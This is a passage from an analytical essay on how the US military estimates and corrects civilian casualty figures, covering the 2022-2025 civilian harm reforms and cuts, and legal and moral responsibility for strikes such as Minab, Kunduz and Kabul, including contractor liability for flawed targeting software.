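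McNamara was less naive than the term "McNamara fallacy" suggests. In December 1965, President Johnson asked him whether there was "no sure victory" whatever the military did. McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic." Some official assessments were also frank. In early 1967, Westmoreland told a conference that the war could go on indefinitely unless the Viet Cong organization collapsed or the United States found a way to stop infiltration from the North. A Defense Department report that November described continuing pressure to exaggerate body counts. In 1969, a group working under Henry Kissinger found that several of the most widely used data sets were "quite unreliable".

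Daddis argues that the deeper failure was strategic. The command collected figures on almost everything, and the original HES alone produced about 90,000 pages a month. But senior officers never agreed on how to win the war or which figures would show they were winning. A body count made some sense in a battle with North Vietnamese regiments, but it could not show whether a village in the Mekong Delta was escaping Viet Cong influence. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly blames the confusion on the lack of a clearer strategy. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes a RAND study by Ben Connable, who extends the criticism to counterinsurgency in general and blames overreliance on combined quantitative data.

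An operation in late 1966 supports this view. American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division in Tay Ninh province. The division withdrew toward its bases in Cambodia and returned after the Americans left, with its political hold on the local villages intact. Even an honest count would not have shown this. But a better strategy would not have removed the incentive to lie, because officers face the same pressure to distort any measure that decides their careers.

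### From body counts to training data

Sensors can now do some of the reporting that people did in Vietnam. After the strike on the radar, a receiver can detect whether the site is still transmitting, and a drone can record where the missile landed. The enemy can still deceive the receiver by switching the radar off, but the attacking unit's commander has less opportunity to protect a career by exaggerating the result.

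Other inputs still depend on people, including the data that units in mosaic warfare send with their bids. If a squadron's reputation depends on how many drones it has ready, its staff may list a drone with a faulty sensor as fit to fly, and the control system will overrate every plan that includes that drone.

The labels "enemy killed" and "no civilians present" are the most vulnerable to reporting incentives. A camera can show that a man fell, but someone has to decide whether he was a fighter, and that person may belong to the unit that fired. Suppose civilians die in 100 of a unit's 1,000 strikes and the unit reports 20 such strikes. Software trained on the reports will estimate the risk of civilian deaths at 2% per strike when it is really 10%, and a test against the unit's other reports will seem to confirm that estimate. The estimate will look more objective than an officer's guess,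 as the computer-scored Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) did, although it rests on the same kind of judgment.

The Army could protect the data with an outside count, which a fair test of civilian harm estimates needs. If investigators examined a random sample of 100 strikes and found civilian deaths in ten, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, so they could reject the unit's figure of 2%. In 1968, Pool and colleagues proposed the cheaper measure of judging advisers on the candor and accuracy of their reports instead of on the progress they reported.

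## How civilian harm reforms were meant to correct estimates

Honest reports from the field improve an estimate only if someone compares them with what planners predicted and then changes the estimation method. Between 2022 and 2024, the Pentagon created most of the offices and rules it needed to do this for civilian harm. In 2025 it cut many of them back, before some had started working properly.

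### The correction loop

Correcting estimates takes five steps. Planners record a prediction before the strike, investigators find out what happened, analysts look for the cause of any difference between the two, someone changes the method or its data, and analysts check whether later estimates are more accurate.

Suppose planners estimate three casualties for each of 200 strikes near apartment blocks in a besieged city, or 600 in all, and investigators later count 900. Analysts visit some of the sites and learn that displaced families have moved in, so the buildings hold 50% more people than the density table assumes. They raise the table's densities for that city by 50%, and the next 200 estimates are about right on average.

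If nobody had kept the predictions, analysts would know that the strikes caused 900 casualties, but not whether planners had expected that many. If nobody had counted the casualties, the estimates would have seemed accurate. Analysts who knew that the estimates were a third too low, but not why, might raise the casualty factor, which applies everywhere, and make accurate estimates for villages too high. If nobody acted on the finding, the next 200 estimates would be just as wrong. Without a later check, analysts would not notice when the displaced families went home. The corrected table would then overstate the danger by half, and commanders might refuse strikes they would have approved on an accurate estimate.

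Something like this loop seems to have worked in Afghanistan. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* recounts that General Dan McNeill, who led the international force, asked for civilian casualty figures that nobody was compiling. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 70% within two years of changes based on such data. Other changes in the war may explain part of the fall, and the improvement came from how forces operated, not necessarily from better estimates. Still, McNerney and colleagues argue that the Pentagon has sometimes wrongly treated assessing harm afterward as secondary to preventing it, because prevention depends on lessons from those assessments.

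### The reforms of 2022 to 2024

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the reforms in January 2022, a few months after the Kabul drone strike. The first result was the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), which had 11 objectives. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), usually called Instruction 3000.17, turned much of the plan into standing rules.

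The Pentagon admitted in the action plan that it had never had a comprehensive, department-wide database on civilian harm. It planned to build one that would draw data on operations from command systems, whether or not anyone suspected harm. This would have given analysts a list that included strikes nobody had complained about. Instruction 3000.17 was weaker on this point. It still required commands to archive data on their strikes as far as practicable, but it listed the database's operational data under assessments and investigations. On a narrow reading, the database could leave out strikes that nobody had assessed.

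Each regional command had to set up a civilian harm assessment cell to collect reports from military units, aid groups, the media and the public. People directly involved in a strike could not assess it. To reduce reviewers' reliance on military images, the department specified that they could conclude that a strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians without examining imagery. Reviewers were to accept a report if there was reason to believe it, unless other information gave them greater reason to disbelieve it.

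The new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would analyze data from all the commands to find the causes of civilian harm, keep an archive and train staff. The Pentagon planned to start with about 30 people and expected to need 50 to 70 in the long run. The collateral damage method can't detect misidentified targets, so the Pentagon also planned "red teams" to challenge identifications before a strike, and standard terms for how certain an identification is.

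Instruction 3000.17 requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to lead periodic reviews of the collateral damage method with the technical group that calculates the weapons' radii. The Chairman's 2024 Instruction 5840.01 also requires periodic review. The Center would regularly check whether past recommendations were still in effect and still had the intended results.

The Pentagon had filled nearly all of the program's 166 positions by October 2024, according to the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2024).

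### Whether anyone has to compare prediction and outcome

Correcting estimates depends on comparing them with the actual results of strikes, which the rules only partly require. After a strike, units carry out a combat assessment under another Joint Chiefs instruction, 3162.02A. They assess the damage to the target, the weapon's performance and any collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again. According to RAND, analysts also compare the collateral damage with the original estimate. If they see signs of civilian casualties, they must tell the assessment cell as soon as practicable.

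That comparison covers one strike at a time, and it comes early, when the military may have little more than aerial video. The assessment cell makes a later, more careful count, for which the Department of Defense lists the minimum data that commands must keep: the date, place and type of operation, details such as the weapon and target, the units involved, the numbers killed and injured, the lessons learned and any resulting orders. The list omits the pre-strike estimate, which would take one more database field to record. A command could therefore follow the rule exactly and leave the Center with hundreds of outcomes and no predictions to compare them with.

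Casualty findings and weapons data also go to different offices. Commands send casualty findings to the Center and the Pentagon's policy office, while the armed services send the technical group data on explosive weight, fragments and accuracy. This works well for correcting errors about blast. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with "weapons and strike analysis", and that may well be true of the blast radii. But analysts would need the casualty findings, not weapons tests, to learn that a population density table is wrong for a besieged city, and the Center was the obvious office to pass those findings on.

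### Strikes that nobody reports

Under Instruction 3000.17, a command must start an assessment when it finds or receives information that a strike may have caused civilian casualties. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it creates selection bias, because the assessed strikes differ systematically from the rest.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 strikes, planners expected no civilian casualties, but 50 strikes hurt civilians, 20 in the open and 30 inside buildings. If the command hears about 15 of the 20 strikes in the open but only five of the 30 on buildings, it will estimate a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%. It will also conclude that three quarters of its failures involve people in the open, although 60% involve people in buildings, and may focus on the smaller problem.

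Selection bias can also make good estimates look too low. For example, planners might estimate three casualties for each of 100 strikes, of which half cause six casualties each and half cause none. The estimates are right on average, but if the command assesses only the strikes that hurt someone, it will find twice as many casualties as planners predicted for those strikes. Doubling the estimates would then raise the predicted total to 600 casualties for strikes that cause 300. Without data on harmless strikes, analysts cannot be sure whether to raise or lower the estimates.

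Official figures suggest that the military relies heavily on outsiders to learn about civilian harm. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, covers its 2025 operations in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). Africa Command acted on six reports that year, two submitted through its website by civil society organizations and four from open sources. None came from its own forces. US Central Command was still assessing 15 incidents in Yemen, all reported by nongovernmental organizations. If a strike hits an area with no phone signal or local journalists, the military may never assess the harm.

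Reports can also arrive years late. In 2025, after civil society groups supplied new information, Africa Command concluded that its April 2018 strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. The annual report that includes this finding also adds eight deaths from a January 2018 operation in Iraq. The military was right to reopen these cases, but findings that take seven years come too late to correct the estimates for strikes carried out soon after the original ones.

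Investigating a random sample of strikes would remove much of the bias. In the example with 1,000 strikes, 980 produced no report, and 30 of those hurt civilians. If investigators examined 100 of the 980 at random, they would find about three such strikes on average and have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Drawing the sample would require a complete list of strikes, which the common database could have supplied.

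### The cuts of 2025

By the end of 2025 the Center had nine people, down from 40 in January, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Seven were civilians and two were service members. Two defense officials confirmed that staffing was the same in July 2026. The Center had also scrapped a database of civilian harm records, apparently the one the action plan had called for, and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

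An AI assistant could help match reports of harm with strike records, which is slow work for nine people. But it cannot look for survivors in a basement, and engineers would need a good archive of past cases to test it. If they trained it on assessments from before the reforms, it might also dismiss deaths that aerial images did not show.

The officials told Turse that the Center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. The command responsible for a strike still has a duty to assess it, but without the Center the investigation would be less independent. Another unit in the same command may assess the strike, and its officers answer to the same commander.

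The instruction apparently remains in force, since the Pentagon still described it as its procedure in August 2026. Congress still requires an annual report on civilian casualties and a public channel for reporting harm, and it has written the Center into law. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told Turse that the Pentagon had kept "a thread of the program" mostly so it could claim to be following the law. Rose (2026) reports in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers warned in August that the administration was endangering service members and might be breaking the law.

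### The argument over the cuts

The Pentagon wanted to save money and focus on fighting. According to a briefing paper by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2025), the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had required an 8% cut in defense programs outside 17 priorities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested he would look for those savings in non-lethal programs that weakened readiness for war. The concern about readiness is reasonable, because officers who review past strikes are not available to plan new ones, and commanders who expect an investigation may hesitate when delay puts their own troops at risk.

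But the savings were small, since the program had 166 positions in a department of more than two million people. The claim about readiness is also hard to reconcile with what commanders wanted. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 about cutting the program, and all of them said he should keep it intact. They would have been the first to suffer if it had hindered their operations. The work was also bipartisan, having grown out of a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during Trump's first term.

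Critics have a weaker case about how much harm the program would have prevented. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. That is plausible, but there is little record to judge it by, because the Center had "minimal time to show value", as Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Turse.

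In August 2026, after much criticism, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program. The following month, it sent no delegation when a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters, even though the United States had helped to found the group (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Which steps still work

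| Step | State in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Record the prediction | The method still requires estimates, but the Pentagon has dropped the database that could have held them beside the outcomes |
| Observe the outcome | Commands still assess cases that come to their attention |
| Find the cause | Commands can study their own strikes, but the Center has little capacity to compare them |
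| Change the method | The Joint Chiefs can still revise it, though the latest known edition predates the cuts |
| Check again | This was largely the Center's job, and nine people can do little of it |

The military still observes outcomes better than the cuts might suggest, since the Pentagon acknowledged the 153 deaths in Yemen. But it interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites for any of the three operations involved, because the areas were contested. Zahn (2026) argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

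The published figures also contain an error. For the strike near Saada, the Department of War's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The published total of 153 deaths matches the table, while using the figure in the text would give 132.

A deeper problem is who counts as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the official total leaves out everyone killed in the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The military describes its targets there as "narco-terrorists" and found no civilian casualties. If planners expected no civilian deaths and the military then classifies none of the dead as civilians, the estimate will look accurate even if some of them were civilians.

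If the Pentagon restores part of the program, the database would probably make estimates more accurate than the AI assistant would. A few analysts could repeat the Joint Staff's 2010 comparison if they had a list of all strikes, the estimate for each and a random sample of outcomes. A regional command could also do this without waiting for the Pentagon, because it should already have the estimates and the strike records.

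## What the commander and the state answer for

Correcting an estimation method can make future strikes safer without anyone being blamed for a past one. But if analysts expected two civilian deaths at the radar site and 40 people died, the victims' families will want to know who answers for the deaths. In law, that depends less on how many people died than on what the commander could have known before the strike.

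### The reasonable commander test

The main treaty rule on proportionality, in Additional Protocol I of 1977, prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", as quoted in Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual*. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a similar rule. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a strike that kills 40 people can be lawful if the commander reasonably expected two deaths. If the commander expected 40 deaths for a trivial gain, the strike can be unlawful even if nobody dies.

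The estimate thus has legal weight, but it covers only the expected civilian casualties, which the commander must compare with the attack's military advantage. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, excerpted in *Read-Ahead Packet, Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), calls proportionality judgments "difficult and subjective comparisons". The manual also lets commanders consider what an attack contributes to the whole war, which no casualty formula measures.

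Lawyers usually trace the rule against hindsight to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 and forced out its inhabitants. He said he feared a Soviet advance, which never came. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), he knew that the Soviets had ships and open land routes, but cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him and acquitted him on this charge, though it imprisoned him for other crimes.

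The rule is now well established, although the case behind it was weak. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarizes research suggesting that Rendulic himself did not think the total devastation was necessary, and that the prosecutors failed to press him on it. Today the rule protects a commander only if the error was both honest and reasonable. Attackers who make an error because they did not check the available information have acted unreasonably. Without the reasonableness requirement, a commander could gain legal protection by not questioning an estimate.

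The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) stated the test in its judgment of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The trial judges considered what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. They also held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully". *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) announced a 20-year sentence, which the appeal judges later raised to life.

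US policy puts more weight on good faith. Before 2023, the DoD manual stated that no legal presumption of civilian status existed. According to Lawfare's comparison of the old and revised texts, the manual now requires good-faith decisions and feasible steps to verify a target. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes a passage that still allows officers to attack "even if they have some doubt". Another Lieber Institute commentary notes that the manual still does not refer to information "reasonably" available. The difference between good faith and reasonableness matters when a commander sincerely trusts an estimate that no competent officer would have trusted, although the duty to verify removes much of that difference.

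### Four versions of a wrong estimate

In the Minab case, planners appear to have mistaken a school for part of a naval base. Such an error concerns the target's identity rather than the expected incidental harm, but the same standard of reasonable information applies. News reports have given conflicting accounts of who knew what, and the commander's legal position depends on which account is true.

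**Nobody could have known.** If the enemy secretly moves families into the radar's control post an hour before the strike, and every feasible check shows only soldiers, the commander has committed no crime and has not been negligent. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* comes closest to describing Minab this way, reporting that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. But it adds that public information and satellite images showed the school, so the error was discoverable. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces kill civilians through an unavoidable mistake. Some think a reasonable mistake means no violation occurred, and others think it excuses only the individual.

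In September 2026, US officials described a case in which a warning never reached the commander. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database, according to ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The New York Times (2026) had earlier reported that Central Command received Defense Intelligence Agency coding that still labeled the building a military target.

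A commander who had no access to the note and no reason to suspect it existed would probably escape individual blame. In a close precedent, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors were out of date. A committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The committee also said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander who knew the databases were disconnected would therefore have a weaker defense.

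The disagreement is over what counts as "available". A note in a system that a person cannot open can hardly count as available to that person. But what the state's own analysts have written down should count as available to the state, because otherwise a military could reduce its obligations by keeping its databases separate.

**The commander ignored a warning.** A CNN report from July 2026 is much more damaging to senior officers. As Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) relays it, both of the military's target databases carried a warning that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Under pressure to produce targets quickly, staff updated the mobile ones first, such as missile launchers, and some of the others still relied on decade-old intelligence. According to the text on Egypt Independent, senior commanders approved those targets anyway, for what two sources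 called "expediency".

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders probably failed to take feasible precautions. Their best defense is that a general warning about thousands of records does not identify which ones are wrong. But a strike on a fixed building, unlike one on a launcher, can wait for a check. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field, so one look at a recent picture might have been enough to reveal the error. It is less clear whether this failure was a crime. Recklessness was enough for the ICTY, but the International Criminal Court's statute requires an attacker to know that the incidental harm will be clearly excessive, and the United States does not belong to that court.

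Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated information, ifeng reports. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If a commander knew that nobody had tested whether Maven could flag outdated information, the commander had no grounds to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a target file was current. The published accounts do not establish that any commander knew.

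Using an untested tool can be lawful. When troops are under fire and the alternative is a guess, its output may be the best information available. But the commander has to treat that output as unverified and make whatever other checks time allows. A commander who does neither, and knows that the risk of hitting civilians could be high, comes close to recklessness. Lawyers disagree about whether states must review the legality of planning software before using it, as Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, because the software influences an attack without carrying it out.

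The accounts of the missing note and the ignored warnings are compatible, because different people may have failed at different points. The Pentagon could clarify this but has been slow to do so. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that Central Command had held the findings of an independent investigation since April. An official said the delay was needed because the failures went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

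### Command responsibility and negligence

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates committed. The United Nations War Crimes Commission recorded the Nuremberg formula that a corps commander is responsible for acts he "knew or ought to have known about". The doctrine fits estimation errors poorly because it normally requires a subordinate's crime, and there is none if everyone below the commander reasonably trusted the software. The doctrine could apply if a general learned that officers were recklessly approving strikes on civilians without reading the files, and did nothing to stop them.

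US military law also punishes carelessness that is not a war crime. Service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty they knew about or should have known about. Causing a death through a lack of ordinary care can be negligent homicide, and involuntary manslaughter requires a more serious disregard for foreseeable consequences. Prosecutors could bring such charges against a commander who ignored a specific warning, even if they could not prove a war crime.

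Commanders and states rarely answer for the harm their air strikes cause. In 2002 an American pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise in Afghanistan and killed four. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter but later dropped the criminal charges. A general found him guilty of dereliction of duty in a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. He received no harsher penalty even though the victims were allied soldiers and Canada was watching closely, so a commander who relied on a faulty estimate of harm to foreign civilians seems unlikely to receive one.

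### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if no officer is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation if they violate the laws of war. This rule suits errors with many small causes. If one agency kept an outdated record, another failed to connect its database, and a tired planner skipped a check, perhaps nobody's fault was serious enough to punish, but the state as a whole still failed to take feasible precautions.

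Normally, one government brings such claims against another. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board, without admitting legal liability. Most victims' governments have less leverage than Iran had, and some are allies that asked for the air support that caused the harm.

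Victims' families can rarely win in an American court. The United States can be sued only where Congress allows it, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or from injuries in a foreign country. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court used the combat exclusion to reject a suit by families of the airliner's victims. Courts have also refused to review targeting decisions, which they consider political questions. One court rejected a suit for that reason in 2017, brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed by a drone. Suing the officer usually fails too, because the government takes the officer's place as defendant. Suits against equipment suppliers face different obstacles.

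That leaves condolence payments, which the military calls *ex gratia* (given as a favor). The military makes them to express sympathy, without admitting fault. A 2019 law lets the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on them. They can reach a family faster than money from a lawsuit and don't require proof that anyone broke the law. But families have no right to them, and the amounts are usually small.

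### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building several hundred meters away that Taliban fighters had seized. Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that they had taken off early without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. The aircraft then left its planned course because of a missile threat, and its targeting system pointed to an empty field. The crew chose the nearest large building that roughly matched the description they had received.

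MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier. About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The headquarters had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match, so the crew was not warned.

The investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counseling to removal from command. Nobody faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" typically applied to intentional acts, and that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. Human Rights Watch objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The Galić judgment supports this reading of the law, but it does not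 show that this crew was reckless. The military paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

### Kabul, August 2021

No one was punished for the drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021. Three days after a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American service members, analysts were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected to carry another bomb. They followed one for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and the containers in his car that looked like explosives probably held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

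Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to punish anyone. His spokesman said the strike resulted from a breakdown in process, not from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

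That explanation may be fair to the people in the operations room, but the Pentagon did not name anyone who answered for designing or approving the process. Such a review is also harder to count on now. Allam reports that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general and lowered the level at which officers may authorize lethal force.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Philosophers had predicted that machines would make such outcomes more common. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behavior nobody could fully predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought this condition fails when an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, because its programmers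 may have warned that it could err, its commander could not foresee or control the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

His argument does not apply directly to planning software. Wood and colleagues insist that critics of military AI specify which type of system they mean, because an objection to one type often fails against another. When software estimates the risk, a human sees the estimate and approves the strike, so there is always someone to hold responsible, though it may not be the right person.

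Madeleine Clare Elish described that problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. An officer with three minutes to approve each target could easily end up in this position. However, the record of American air strikes offers only limited support for her prediction. The military lightly disciplined 16 people after the Kunduz strike and nobody after the Kabul strike.

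The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders who choose to rely on a tool are responsible for the results, as they are when they rely on a scout or an artillery table. Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, argued that armed forces already divide responsibility along the chain of command and can extend it to developers and to the leaders who decide how a system is used. This is persuasive for a general who could have refused the software or demanded more tests, but much less so for a captain whose orders require its use.

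### Owning a risk on wrong information

Suppose a commander relies on software that estimates a 2% chance that each strike will kill civilians, when the true chance is 10%. Over 100 strikes, the commander accepts about two that kill civilians and gets about ten. It would be odd to say that the commander accepted all ten, just as a pilot who agrees to fly in bad weather has not accepted the risk of a cracked wing that a mechanic concealed. But a pilot who knows that the mechanic never inspects wings has accepted that risk. Likewise, the commander is responsible for the risk that the estimate is wrong, to the extent that they knew how unreliable it was or had a real opportunity to find out.

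Responsibility also depends on whether the right number would have changed the decision. A commander who would have approved the strikes at 10% can hardly use the false 2% as an excuse. If the commander would have refused, the estimate helped to cause the deaths, and much of the responsibility moves to whoever supplied it. After a disaster, nearly everyone will say they would have refused. Mosaic warfare would provide better evidence, because the commander enters a risk tolerance before seeing any plan. A recorded limit of 5% would make it credible that the commander would have refused at 10%.

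A commander may have to answer for a strike even when he is not to blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels a regret that a bystander would not. The Army's rule that commanders can't delegate responsibility makes most sense if responsibility here doesn't require blame. It obliges commanders to explain the strike, correct the record and see that the victims get help, whether or not a court could convict the commander.

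### Dividing the ownership

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that responsibility becomes diffuse as systems grow more autonomous. They propose mandatory human checkpoints, transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. A log is useful only if it is clear beforehand who was supposed to do what. One possible division gives each person the part of the estimate they can control:

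| Person | What they state in advance | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Source and date of each record, and any open warnings | Old records, and warnings that reach nobody |
| Tester | Conditions tested, number of trials and error rates | Claims that go beyond the tests |
| Approving official | Where units may use the software, and with which checks | Permission to use it outside those limits |
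| Commander | Risk tolerance, and reasons for overriding any warning | The decision to strike and the checks skipped |

If the published accounts of Minab are right, the data owners would have to explain the old coding and the note in the disconnected system. The testers and the approving official would have to explain why staff believed that Maven would catch outdated files. The commanders would have to answer for bypassing the warnings, if they did. None of these duties reduces the others. If they did, adding people to the process would make each person less responsible, until nobody was responsible for much.

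The arrangement would tempt testers to protect themselves with vague caveats. A label such as "not validated for all combat conditions" applies to every tool, and would push the whole risk back onto the commander. A caveat should therefore state the condition and the likely size of the error, for example that the software missed half the residents in a test on besieged towns. Junior officers would also need the right to refuse any estimate that lacks a current caveat, because otherwise they would be signing for a risk they could not decline.

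Someone outside the chain of command would have to read the logs. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved in the Minab strike had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

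## When the supplier of flawed software can be sued

Victims' families can rarely sue the United States or the officer who approved a strike, so the company that supplied the software may be the only defendant left. The company has no sovereign immunity, but it can raise the government contractor defense, which judges created for suppliers of military equipment. Whether this defense covers software that understates civilian harm depends mostly on how closely officials examined the flawed part.

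### The helicopter hatch

In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer under Virginia tort law. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict.

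In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that federal law can displace, or preempt, state tort law when a manufacturer is sued over a military design that officials chose. Justice Antonin Scalia based his reasoning on the government's own immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits over the carelessness of federal employees, but not over choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Scalia counted the design of military equipment among these choices because it can mean trading safety for combat effectiveness. He argued that if juries could hold manufacturers liable for such designs, suppliers would refuse the work or raise their prices, and the government would end up paying despite its immunity.

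A supplier has the defense if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in question. Scalia added the third to remove a reason for suppliers to keep quiet. Without it, they might lose the contract by giving a warning but would face no liability for withholding one.

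He also gave two examples of purchases that the defense would not normally cover. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rules. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He added that contractors had repeatedly asked Congress for such a defense without getting one. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that many critics have found the ruling inconsistent with Scalia's usual insistence on the text of the law. The defense has nevertheless lasted. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a case in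 which the defense defeated claims against the makers of an Osprey aircraft that crashed after its engine took in sand.

### Extending the defense to combat

Boyle died in training, but the first major wartime case arose after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of some of the 290 dead sued the government for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defense system for defective design. Relatives of four other passengers brought a separate suit against the United States and 12 defense contractors, according to Judge Tashima's opinion in that case.

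The claim against the government failed because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, writing for the federal appeals court for the western states, gave three reasons for the exclusion. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. Compensating a few victims of negligence would make little sense when the military deliberately harms so many others in war. And few Americans would want to punish service members for actions they took to save their own lives.

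Reinhardt then applied the exclusion to the Aegis makers, although the exclusion does not mention contractors and the act's definition of a federal agency leaves them out. He held that in combat "no duty of reasonable care" is owed to the people against whom the military directs force, and that a suit against the manufacturers would create such a duty. His reasons fit sailors much better than engineers, who have time to test the software they design. Because the court dismissed the case, no jury considered whether Aegis had a defect. If the system correctly identified the aircraft, as Kahn and colleagues say, the design claim might have failed anyway, or depended on how the screens presented the information.

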